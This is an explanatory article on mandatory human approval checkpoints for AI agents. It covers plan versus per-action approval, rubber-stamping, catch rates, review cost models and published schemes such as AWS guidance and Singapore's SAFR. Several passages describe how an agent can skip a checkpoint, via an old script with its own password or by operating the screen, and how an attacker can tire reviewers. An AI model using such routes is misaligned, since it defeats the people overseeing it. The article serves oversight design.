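# Mandatory human checkpoints in AI-assisted planning: preventing skipped and unexamined approvals

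## What a mandatory checkpoint is and how it fails

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, databases, email or payments. Many organisations that use agents require a person to approve the agent's plan, or particular steps of it, before work continues. A checkpoint, which engineers also call an approval gate, is a point in a workflow where work must stop until the system has recorded an approval. Organisations introduce checkpoints to catch errors before they do damage and, in some cases, to meet legal requirements for human oversight.

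Agents now run for hours at a time and produce more approval requests than people can read. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write that a single coding task, such as reworking a program's login module, can set off dozens of approval prompts.

### From a request to actions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an agent's work in an April 2026 post as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is complete or it needs a person's input. In the post's example, an agent processing receipts from a business trip plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category and submit the claim through the company's expense system. The system then flags a hotel charge above the nightly limit. The agent has no information about the limit, so it asks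 to look up the expense policy and, with the user's permission, adds what it finds to the plan and continues. The plan has therefore changed by the end of the task, which matters to anyone who approved the first version.

An agent's model can act on the expense system only by requesting actions. The software around the model, known as the harness, either passes each request to a tool or holds it back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, describes this as the model proposing, the harness mediating and the environment changing. A checkpoint has to be in the harness or the tools, because those are the only places where software can stop a request. The plan may also be written by one agent and executed by another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which a planning agent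 breaks a goal into parts and hands the individual steps to other agents.

### Where a person can stand

A person can approve the plan, approve each action, watch the agent while it runs, or check the results afterwards.

In plan approval, the user makes one decision about a whole plan before any of it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers this in Plan Mode, where the user reads the plan, edits it if necessary and approves it, and can still intervene later. The reviewer sees how the steps fit together and has to decide only once. However, Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. For example, a plan may include the step "remove test records", but the command that later runs may target the live table.

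Per-action approval requires a person to decide on each step just before the agent takes it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a system for personal AI agents, describes a typical procedure. When the agent tries to use a tool that needs consent, the software pauses, saves the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call, and sends them to the user. The user sees the exact command, but only one command at a time, and may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

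A person who watches the agent while it runs can stop it partway. This works well where harm builds up slowly, but hardly at all for an action that finishes in under a second. Later monitoring means checking actions after they have run, with the ability to stop further work and repair damage. Unlike an approver, who sees only what the agent proposed, a person who checks afterwards can see what happened. A live watcher who learns of each action only once it is complete is also doing later monitoring, with a shorter delay.

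Later monitoring is not enough when an action cannot be undone. Zhu and Cai write that if the agent commits such an action before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to make a similar distinction. The agent can take safe, reversible actions freely. It can also take recoverable actions, but the user receives a notice and can reverse them. It must wait for approval before actions such as deleting data or sending money.

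Organisations mix these positions and settle many cases in advance through standing rules. A standing rule allows all actions of a given kind, forbids them, or refers them to a person. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the software usually applies the rules that forbid actions first, then the rules that allow them, and sends whatever remains to a person. Some organisations also use machine review, in which a separate model or program decides whether an action may run. This can reduce the number of requests that reach people, but it is not human approval.

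### What makes a checkpoint mandatory

A checkpoint is mandatory when the next step cannot run without a recorded approval, regardless of what the agent has concluded or what the user normally does.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a clear example of a mandatory checkpoint. An agent that runs series of experiments on a laboratory instrument first proposes a plan, which names the samples it may touch, the objective, the method and a budget of injections. The plan moves through four states in a fixed order: draft, approved, executing and completed. Nothing can enter the instrument's queue until a person clicks Approve. If the person refuses, the plan stays a draft, and the agent can revise it and ask again. After approval, the agent works without asking further questions, and the software checks every submission against the approved limits.

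The record also has to preserve what the person approved. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete request as a snapshot, including the tool, its parameters and a risk assessment, and suspends that line of work. Once the approval arrives, the system restores the snapshot and resumes from the same point, so it runs the same request the reviewer saw. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime, which removes a common objection to mandatory checkpoints, that one slow reviewer stops everything.

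Many arrangements that look like checkpoints depend on the agent's habit of asking. An agent may ask a person for help because it lacks information. *SemaClaw* rightly distinguishes such questions from requests for permission, because an agent that asks on its own initiative can also proceed without asking. A written instruction to the agent ("always ask before deleting") has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues compare it to asking the agent to promise to behave, because the model that is supposed to obey the instruction also interprets it.

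xAI's coding agent is an intermediate case, according to the company's documentation. When the agent finishes planning in plan mode, the software opens the plan for review, even if the settings approve actions automatically. But the user or the agent decides whether to enter plan mode, and xAI advises users to skip it for obvious bug fixes, renames and similar changes. The checkpoint is therefore not mandatory, because a change can reach the code without a plan.

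### One plan from request to result

A hypothetical company's agents write 500 plans a month for changes to its customer database, and ten of them (2%) contain a harmful error. The company requires human approval of every plan, which means about 24 decisions each working day.

One day an employee asks an agent to tidy up the customer addresses, which sit partly in an old table and partly in a new one. The agent proposes four steps:

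1. Copy the addresses that exist only in the old table into the new one.
2. Check that no customer is missing from the new table.
3. Switch the ordering and delivery programs to the new table.
4. Permanently delete the old table.

This plan is one of the ten harmful ones, because the monthly billing program also reads the old table and the agent's search missed it. An agent can make this kind of error without ill intent. Engineers at Anthropic describe agents that treat a shared resource as if it were only for testing, and others that delete something they judged to be in the way.

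The harness saves the plan as a draft, suspends the work and sends the plan to a database administrator. She runs her own search for anything else that reads the old table and finds the billing program. She rejects the plan and explains why. The agent adds a step that moves the billing program off the old table and submits a second version, which she approves. The harness stores that version with her name and the time, then runs the steps one by one, comparing each with the stored plan.

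The company could add a per-action approval before the deletion. The administrator would then have the result of step 2, which did not exist when she approved the plan. But if every plan had four steps and every step needed its own approval, the company would have 2,000 decisions a month instead of 500. A colleague who checks the database the morning after the deletion can find out whether billing works, but nobody can restore the table.

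### Skipping and unexamined approval

The first version of the plan could also have destroyed the billing data in spite of the checkpoint, in two different ways.

A checkpoint is skipped when work that needed approval goes ahead without it. For example, an agent might be able to start an old maintenance script that has its own database password. If it deletes the table through that script, the request never reaches the checkpoint. Zhu and Cai describe a more general form of this problem. An agent may normally use a program's structured interface, where software can check each call, and fall back on operating the screen with mouse and keyboard when that interface is inadequate. Unless the same policy covers both routes, the agent can bypass the controls by using the screen. A step can also go ahead without approval when a reviewer does not answer in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic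 AI* lists proceeding with a "safe default" as one option in that case, and the default could be to run the step.

Unexamined approval, or rubber-stamping, means that a person approves a request without judging it. Here the administrator has twenty plans in her queue, reads the title "Tidy up customer addresses" and clicks Approve. The harness works as designed, but the billing program still loses its table. As causes, Zhu and Cai mention prompts that come too often, are too technical or arrive after the meaningful decision, as well as recommendations that the agent has framed with confidence. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI systems also slowly degrades the capacities that oversight requires. This is a position paper, so the claim needs separate evidence.

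Skipping the checkpoint and approving without examination cause the same damage. If the checkpoint was skipped, an auditor who compares the database log with the approval record can find a deletion that has no matching approval. The same comparison won't reveal an unexamined approval, because the records match.

For this reason, fixing one failure may not fix the other. If the company takes the password out of the maintenance script, the administrator will still read only titles. She may read even less, because each route the company closes sends more requests to her queue. A better review screen and more time per plan won't stop a deletion that never appears on the screen. Some ways of reducing overload also let more actions skip approval. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" spares the user future prompts by permanently widening the range of actions the agent can take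 without asking, and that fully automatic modes remove approvals altogether.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

To judge how well a reviewer works, it helps to borrow from the study of perception. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that indicate a problem. The same approach fits approvals. A request is either harmful or acceptable, and the reviewer either refuses or approves it. With invented results for the company's 500 plans, the four outcomes look like this:

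| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful plans (10)** | 6 | 4 |
| **Acceptable plans (490)** | 49 | 441 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses, here 49 out of 490, or 10%.

Neither figure means much alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but stops all work. One who refuses a random tenth of plans has a catch rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 10%, so the gap between the two rates indicates whether a reviewer can tell harmful plans from acceptable ones. Because harmful plans are rare, even the fairly competent reviewer in the table is wrong in 49 of her 55 refusals, and her colleagues will notice those mistakes.

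The overall share of approvals is a poor substitute for these rates. A perfect reviewer would approve 490 of the 500 plans, or 98%, and a reviewer who looks at nothing would approve 100%, so the high approval rates seen in practice do not by themselves prove that nobody is reading. A low catch rate does not prove inattention either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists the person's ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition. If the plan does not list the programs that read the old table, and the administrator cannot search for them, careful reading will not reveal the error.

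The catch rate covers only the plans that reach the reviewer. If a share *s* of plans skips the checkpoint and the reviewer has a catch rate *c*, the checkpoint stops (1 − *s*) × *c* of the harmful plans, assuming that harmful plans skip it as often as others do. With 20% skipping and a catch rate of 60%, it stops 48% of them. Ending all skipping would raise this to 60%. But if the catch rate is only 10%, ending all skipping raises the share from 8% to 10%, or one more plan caught every five months if there are ten harmful plans a month. A reviewer with a catch rate of 90% would still stop only 72% of the harmful plans if a fifth of them skipped the checkpoint.

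The company in the example does not know which ten plans are harmful, and it learns that the reviewer missed one only when something breaks. It can estimate the catch rate with planted tests, which are harmless requests made to look harmful. It mixes these with the real requests and counts how many of them the reviewer refuses.

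## Deciding which steps need approval before they run

The company in the example sends all 500 of its monthly plans to its database administrator, including many whose mistakes a colleague could repair the next morning. According to the AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and sending none gives the agent unlimited freedom. To avoid both, the company has to decide how to handle each kind of action the agent takes.

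### Listing and rating the actions

The list should cover everything the agent can do with its tools and passwords, even things it has never done. The old maintenance script with its own database password belongs on it. Entries should describe effects, because the same tool can do both harmless and ruinous things. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mouse click is a very simple action but can confirm a destructive operation. The list should therefore have entries like "delete a table" and "confirm a payment" rather than "click".

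The company then rates each action on four points: whether anyone can reverse it, how large the loss could be, who would bear the loss, and how soon monitoring would detect an error. Who bears the loss matters because a company may accept a risk to its own data for the sake of speed, but its customers have not agreed to the risk of being billed incorrectly. Their losses are also easy to overlook, since they may never appear in the company's accounts. Monitoring is fast enough only if it detects an error while repair is still possible. If the company keeps backups for seven days and an error first shows in the monthly billing run, the backups are no help.

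For the customer database, the ratings might look like this:

| Action | Reversible? | Possible loss | Who bears it | When monitoring notices | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count customers in both tables | Changes nothing | Negligible | Company | Not needed | Run freely |
| Copy addresses to the new table | Yes, from a backup | Some staff time | Company | Same day | Run with later monitoring |
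| Switch the delivery program to the new table | Yes, by switching back | Some late parcels | Company and customers | Within hours | Run with later monitoring |
| Permanently delete the old table | No | Failed billing | Company and customers | Up to a month later | Wait for approval |
| Delete all backups | No | Possibly the whole business | Everyone with an account | When someone needs a backup | Forbidden |

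An action belongs in the forbidden group if the agent does not need it, or if missing even one harmful request in review would cause a loss too large for the company to risk.

Reading is at the top of most such lists, but it is harmless only if the agent cannot pass on what it reads. An agent that can read customer records and also send email can leak them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns about actions that are safe individually but dangerous together, so the company should also look at combinations. The same paper describes a trade-off in how finely to sort actions. If the groups are few and broad, the software holds up safe actions, but a list with very many narrow groups is hard to keep current.

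People will disagree about the ratings. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions of coding agents, most of them deliberately difficult, and had a language model label them in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance reviewer. The model labelled 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between real people could be higher or lower, but the result is a good reason to have two people rate the list separately and settle their differences before an agent starts work.

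### What review adds to monitoring

Ratings are enough to decide the easy cases. For those in the middle, the company can estimate whether an approval is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a plan is harmful, *L* the loss if it runs and nobody repairs the damage, and *c* the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful plan. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring detects the damage in time, and *r* the share of the loss the company can then recover.

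With no controls, the expected loss per plan is *pL*. Review alone averts *pLc*. Monitoring alone averts *pLdr*, which leaves *pL*(1 − *dr*). If the company has both, monitoring deals only with the harmful plans that the reviewer missed, and the remaining loss is (1 − *c*)*pL*(1 − *dr*). Adding review to monitoring therefore averts a further

*pL*(1 − *dr*) − (1 − *c*)*pL*(1 − *dr*) = *cpL*(1 − *dr*).

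Review is worth adding when this amount exceeds the burden of reviewing, which includes the reviewer's time, the delay to the work and the trouble that false rejections cause.

Suppose that for the company's plans *p* is 0.02, *L* is $50,000, *d* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.9. The expected loss without controls is $1,000 a plan. Monitoring averts 72% of that loss (0.8 × 0.9), or $720, and leaves $280. Suppose also that a review costs $40: $20 for 15 minutes of the administrator's time, $10 for delay and $10 for false rejections. The false-rejection figure assumes that she rejects about 10% of acceptable plans and that each mistaken rejection costs $100 in rework and a second review.

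At a catch rate of 60%, review averts another $168 in losses per plan, well above its $40 cost. At a catch rate of 14% (a measured figure, discussed later with the causes of unexamined approval), it averts about $39, slightly less than it costs. Over a month of 500 plans, review costs $20,000 and averts $84,000 in losses at the higher catch rate or $19,600 at the lower one.

When a plan instead ends in a permanent deletion, nobody can recover the table, so *r* is 0 and monitoring averts no loss, however quickly it detects the deletion. Review averts $600 at a catch rate of 60% and $140 at 14%. Even a poor reviewer is worth having, because review breaks even at a catch rate of only 4%, compared with about 14% for the recoverable plans.

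The company could also make the deletion reversible by having the agent rename the old table, which the software would then remove after 60 days. If that restores *d* to 0.8 and *r* to 0.9, monitoring averts $720 per plan, more than the careful reviewer averted on the permanent deletion. The waiting period has to be longer than a month because the billing program may not look for the table until its next run. Where possible, the company should make a step reversible before adding a checkpoint. This does not work for a payment to a fraudster or an email to the wrong person.

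### How far to trust the result

All the inputs in the example are invented, and a real company would have to guess some of its own. The table shows how much value review adds to monitoring when one input changes and the others stay the same. Review is worthwhile only if it adds more than $40.

| Change | Catch rate 14% | Catch rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $39 | $168 |
| Loss of $10,000 instead of $50,000 | $8 | $34 |
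| Harm in 0.5% of plans instead of 2% | $10 | $42 |
| Monitoring notices in time in 50% of cases instead of 80% | $77 | $330 |
| Monitoring notices in time in 95% of cases | $20 | $87 |
| Nothing recoverable | $140 | $600 |

The company can measure the cost of a review from time records, *r* by practising a restoration from backup, *d* by deliberately introducing faults, and *c* with planted tests. The chance of harm is much harder to establish because harmful plans are rare. If experts examine 50 plans thoroughly and find one harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%. With a catch rate of 60%, review breaks even at a harm rate of about 0.5%, which is within that range, so the sample is too small to show whether review is worthwhile.

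An average loss can also be misleading. Ten harmful plans that cost $50,000 on average might be nine that cost $5,000 each and one that costs $455,000. In that case the company gains most by learning what distinguishes the expensive plans and reviewing only those. It may also be reasonable for the company to pay more than the amount given by the formula to avoid a loss that would bankrupt it.

The formula holds only if the reviewer and the monitoring miss errors independently. Often they do not, because an obvious error is easy to see both before and after the step runs. If monitoring would detect 95% of the errors that the reviewer can catch, while its overall rate is still 80%, review with a 60% catch rate adds $87 instead of $168. But a reviewer who knows about a planned merger may recognise a mistake that no automatic check would find, which makes the review worth more than the formula's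 estimate.

Errors can also spread, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm from an unreviewed action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. In the model, *k* is the cost of a review, *h* is the harm from one unreviewed action before errors spread, and *β* is how strongly errors spread. If *β* is zero, the best policy is to review every action when *h* exceeds *k* and none otherwise. If errors do spread and *h* is below *k*, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*k* − *h*)/(2*βh*), as long as this lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, an agent's harm per action is a third of the review cost and the formula gives 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of the actions, even though each review costs more than the direct harm it prevents.

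The model is conceptual, and its parameters do not come from data. Its rule for the case without spreading also assumes a perfect reviewer. With a catch rate of 60%, harm would have to exceed the review cost by two thirds before reviewing everything was worthwhile. The point about spreading still holds for agents that write data other agents read, and a company with such agents should include the later damage in *L*.

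Some checkpoints serve purposes that the calculation doesn't include. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even when reviewers rarely intervene. He adds that a bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls. If the law requires a person to approve a loan refusal, the company has to comply regardless of the calculation's result. It can still use the calculation to decide how much more to spend on making that approval careful.

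### How many reviewers the work needs

The number of reviewers needed is the number of requests per hour, multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by 60. The company's 24 plans a day are three an hour over an eight-hour day. At 15 minutes each, they require 0.75 of a reviewer, or six hours of the administrator's day. If she has only two hours to spare, she can review eight plans properly. Either the other 16 wait, or she spends five minutes on each plan and probably catches fewer of the errors.

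Requests also arrive unevenly, so a queue forms when the reviewer is busy most of the time. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, a plan waits 45 minutes on average before the administrator starts on it. If agents produce 20% more plans, she is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to two and a quarter hours. The $10 included in the review cost for delay would then be far too low.

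Reviewers' workload depends on how often agents reach a checkpoint, not just on how many checkpoints there are. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost of a case, such as one purchase order moving through a company. The formula counts every decision at the cost of an automatic one, then adds the extra cost of a human decision for each expected visit to a step that needs approval. An agent that goes back to such a step three times while correcting its work creates three requests. A company should therefore count requests in its logs before it sets a new checkpoint.

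Review can become the largest part of an agent's running cost. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while the language model made up 20 to 25%. This is a single case, and he reports it second-hand.

Limiting how many actions a person reviews can also make a checkpoint safer. Turan first looked for the policy with the lowest total penalty on the 125 actions, counting 50 for letting through an action that should be blocked and 1 for sending a person a safe one. That policy sent almost everything to the person, but the calculation assumed the person's judgement was perfect. Turan then simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

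With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the software sent every action. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the software sent everything. These high failure rates are partly due to the difficult test set and weak automatic scoring. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of sending only some actions follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has yet fitted this fatigue curve to real people. A company cannot use the simulation to find its own limit, but the results show why the catch rate in the formula should be the rate under the expected load rather than that of a fresh reviewer.

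The same simulation covered an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones to tire the reviewer. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for approval, adding 50 routine actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fixed limit on each reviewer's load over a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. The company would also track how long requests have been waiting and how long reviewers spend on each. When the load reaches the limit, the company should keep the reviews that prevent the most loss per minute. At a catch rate of 60%, a 15-minute review of a plan with a permanent deletion prevents $40 of loss per minute, compared with about $11 for a recoverable plan. If 100 of the 500 plans contain such a deletion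 and only these go to the administrator, she has about five a day and can spend half an hour on each.

Someone who sees only rare and difficult cases may lose skill as ordinary work becomes less familiar. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore also recommends that people make some decisions themselves.

### Two published schemes

AWS proposes a baseline in which agents can read data without approval, a single reviewer approves low-risk changes, and higher-risk operations, such as payments, deletions and messages to people outside the company, need stricter approval.

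The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for AI agents in finance with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. The framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), places a check between every decision an agent makes and its execution. According to *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the software compares each proposed action with the institution's rules and chooses whether to deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe it. "Observe" means the action proceeds but is flagged for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore.

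| Assignment | AWS | SAFR |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Reading data | Auto-execute |
| Run with later monitoring | No separate level | Observe |
| Wait for approval | Low-risk changes; stricter for payments, deletions and outside messages | Escalate |
| Forbidden | No separate level | Deny |

The AWS baseline and SAFR differ mainly on small, reversible changes. The AWS baseline has a person approve them, while SAFR allows a bank to let them run and monitor them. The cost formula favours SAFR's approach. If a change has a 1% chance of causing $500 of damage, even a perfect reviewer prevents at most $5 of expected damage, far less than the review costs. A company that follows the AWS baseline literally may create the flood of approval requests that AWS itself warns about.

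AWS advises sorting requests with fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent might be manipulated into rating a dangerous request as low-risk. The rules should combine the kind of action with circumstances such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), an article promoting a company's monitoring software, lists five factors for SAFR: reversibility, the amount of money, the severity for customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. Neither list includes how quickly monitoring would detect a mistake, which changes the value of review by a factor of almost four in the example above.

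SAFR is an industry proposal. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said in a speech on 19 November that controls should become stronger as an agent's discretion and the impact of its actions grow (The Straits Times, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). Discretion is a useful addition to the ratings because an agent that pays an invoice a person has selected has fewer ways to go wrong than one that also chooses which invoices to pay.

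In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft guidelines that included human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds, Reuters reported. The final version recommends clear, risk-based triggers for approval, according to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*. A threshold for single payments would miss an agent that makes twenty payments just below it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) addresses this by letting the program that coordinates the agents also request review when costs accumulate or behaviour looks unusual.

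Companies will want to relax these rules as agents build good track records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this if developers base the decision on data about the agent's performance. But a good record lowers only the estimate of *p*. If 500 plans with permanent deletions have caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.6%. With a loss of $50,000 and a catch rate of 60%, review would avert up to $180 in expected losses per plan, so the record alone does not justify removing that checkpoint.

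### One checkpoint on outgoing messages

Individual users face the same choice without a risk department to help them. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026. They used a language model to select first-person accounts, which left 73,093 posts, and to label what mattered to each writer and whether the writer got it. One researcher closely read a sample of 240 excerpts.

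One user in the sample, whose agent contacted outside people, kept a single checkpoint, "nothing sends without a human," and had no other decisions to make. The choice fits the ratings above, because the user can discard a bad draft without harm until it is sent. Once someone has read the message, the user cannot recall it, and other people may bear the consequences.

Users complained when their agents interrupted them during the work. One asked how to stop a computer from requesting permission for things the user had just told the agent to do. Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to authorise each step. Ma and colleagues conclude that setting a boundary in advance and reading a record afterwards burden users little, while having to answer a request in the middle of a task burdens them a good deal. Writers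 had got what mattered to them in 29.4% of the 1,914 posts that mainly concerned the effort of supervision, compared with 67.7% of posts about whether the agent completed its task.

These figures describe posts rather than people, since one user may have written many, and the language model's labels contain errors. The study is good evidence of what users find tolerable, but it did not measure whether any checkpoint prevented harm, and the outgoing-message rule comes from a single account. A checkpoint on sending also does not protect the files on the user's own computer, which the agent can delete without sending anything. Another user in the study addressed that risk by running OpenClaw on a rented server, where it had no access to those files.

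## Approving a whole plan, and what that approval leaves open

After a company decides which work needs human approval, it must choose whether reviewers approve a whole plan or each action. Approving a whole plan interrupts them far less, but the agent can still depart from the plan after the reviewer approves it.

### The case for one decision

At 15 minutes a plan, the database administrator spends 125 hours a month reviewing the example company's 500 plans. If she had to approve all 2,000 steps separately in the same time, she would have less than four minutes for each.

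A reviewer who sees the whole plan can also see how its steps depend on one another. Deleting an old address table, for example, is safe only if the agent has copied every address and moved every program that reads the table. A request that shows only the deletion command doesn't show whether the agent has done either. With the whole plan, she can ask why it moves two programs when three use the table.

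Corrections are easiest to make at this point, because the agent has not yet touched any data or money. When she rejects the first version of the address plan, the agent only has to add one step to a document. If she noticed the missing billing program only when the deletion request arrived, the ordering and delivery programs would already be running on the new table, and someone would have to decide whether to switch them back.

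In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) similarly describe plans as a way for users to verify that the system has understood the request and will follow the right procedure. They add that people may accept a coherent, plausible plan as uncritically as any other AI output. Whether plan approval works therefore depends on how well people judge plans.

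### What the rejection figures show

Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its individual permission requests, according to the company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more often.

That may be true, but a developer may also reject a plan that poses no danger, for example because they prefer a different software library, want a smaller change or have just remembered a requirement. If the agent revised every rejected plan until the user approved it, a 39% rejection rate would mean about 64 rejections for every 100 approved plans, which ordinary drafting could easily produce.

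Danger also can't explain most of the rejections unless dangerous plans are very common. At the example company, a 39% rejection rate would mean 195 rejections a month, but only ten of its plans are harmful. Even if the reviewer caught all ten, 185 rejections would have other causes.

Permission requests mostly concern routine commands that even a careful reader would approve, while a plan contains many choices that a user might dislike. Users may also ask for a plan mainly when a task is difficult or unclear. The rejection rates for permission requests and plans could therefore differ widely even if people read both with equal care.

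A 39% rejection rate suggests that users do not simply approve plans out of habit, since most of those who reject a plan have presumably formed some opinion of it. To find out whether users notice dangers, Anthropic would have to plant faults in plans and count the rejections. It ran such a test on individual commands, and most testers missed the danger, but it reported no such test for plans. The post also promotes Anthropic's own machine review as a replacement for permission requests, and it does not give the number of plans or the reasons users rejected them.

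### An experiment with flawed and correct plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can change an agent's plan. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The first three tasks, which people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, came with flawed plans, and the other three with correct ones.

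About half the participants had to accept the agent's plan as it was, and the others could edit, add, delete or split steps. In each half, the agent then carried out the plan automatically for about half the people. The rest checked every action and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different one. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

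The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

| Involvement of the user | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarms | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Checks each action | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Edits the plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Edits the plan and checks each action | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

The third group came closest to plan approval, since its members worked on the plan and the agent then ran it without further questions. It had the lowest average accuracy, but the differences between the four averages were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that involving users in the plan makes results better or worse overall.

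On the alarm task, editing did make results significantly worse. The task was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, but move Thursday's to eight in the evening. The agent's plan was correct, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time without user involvement. Accuracy fell to 75% when users could edit the plan before the agent ran it automatically. Participants used the delete-step button more than twice as often as the add-step button, so some may have removed details the agent needed. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a plan can't damage it directly, but can still ask for a harmful revision.

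Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The test software turned each main step into a single action, so the agent carried out only the first transaction. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, and 10% to 13% of them got a correct result. Those who could only check actions could not return to the plan, and none of them succeeded.

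The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Editing the plan could not prevent this, because the mistake happened later. Checking each action raised accuracy from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of the people who did so still got a wrong result. The improvement was significant in an analysis that excluded plans that editing had made worse.

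He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. On average, trust was calibrated 50% or 51% of the time in all four groups, so working on the plan did not help participants judge it. Participants trusted nearly every plan. At least 90% of those who saw the unedited plan for the television repair trusted it, although its last step matched no action the agent could take.

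This measure compares trust with the quality of the plan, not the result, so an approver can judge a plan correctly and still be wrong about what will happen. In the group with no involvement, 81% trusted the plan for the trip to Japan. This trust counted as calibrated because the plan was correct, but only 6% of the trips came out right. The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, so trust in it counted as misplaced, yet the agent succeeded 78% of the time.

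The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models of 2026. Current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to their performance. The finding on trust may apply to them better, because stronger models could write even more convincing plans, with faults that are rarer and harder to find. However, the participants had only pennies at stake and could not reject a plan outright. A database administrator responsible for the result might do better.

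### Newer experiments on plan review

Ghosh and colleagues studied 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Before seeing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and it did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions may have had no benefit or even done harm. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful than the one about assumptions, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide to what works.

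*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which participants checked a record of the steps taken by an agent that operates a computer. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An approval screen with the same effect would make reviewers more confident in their decisions, even when those decisions were wrong.

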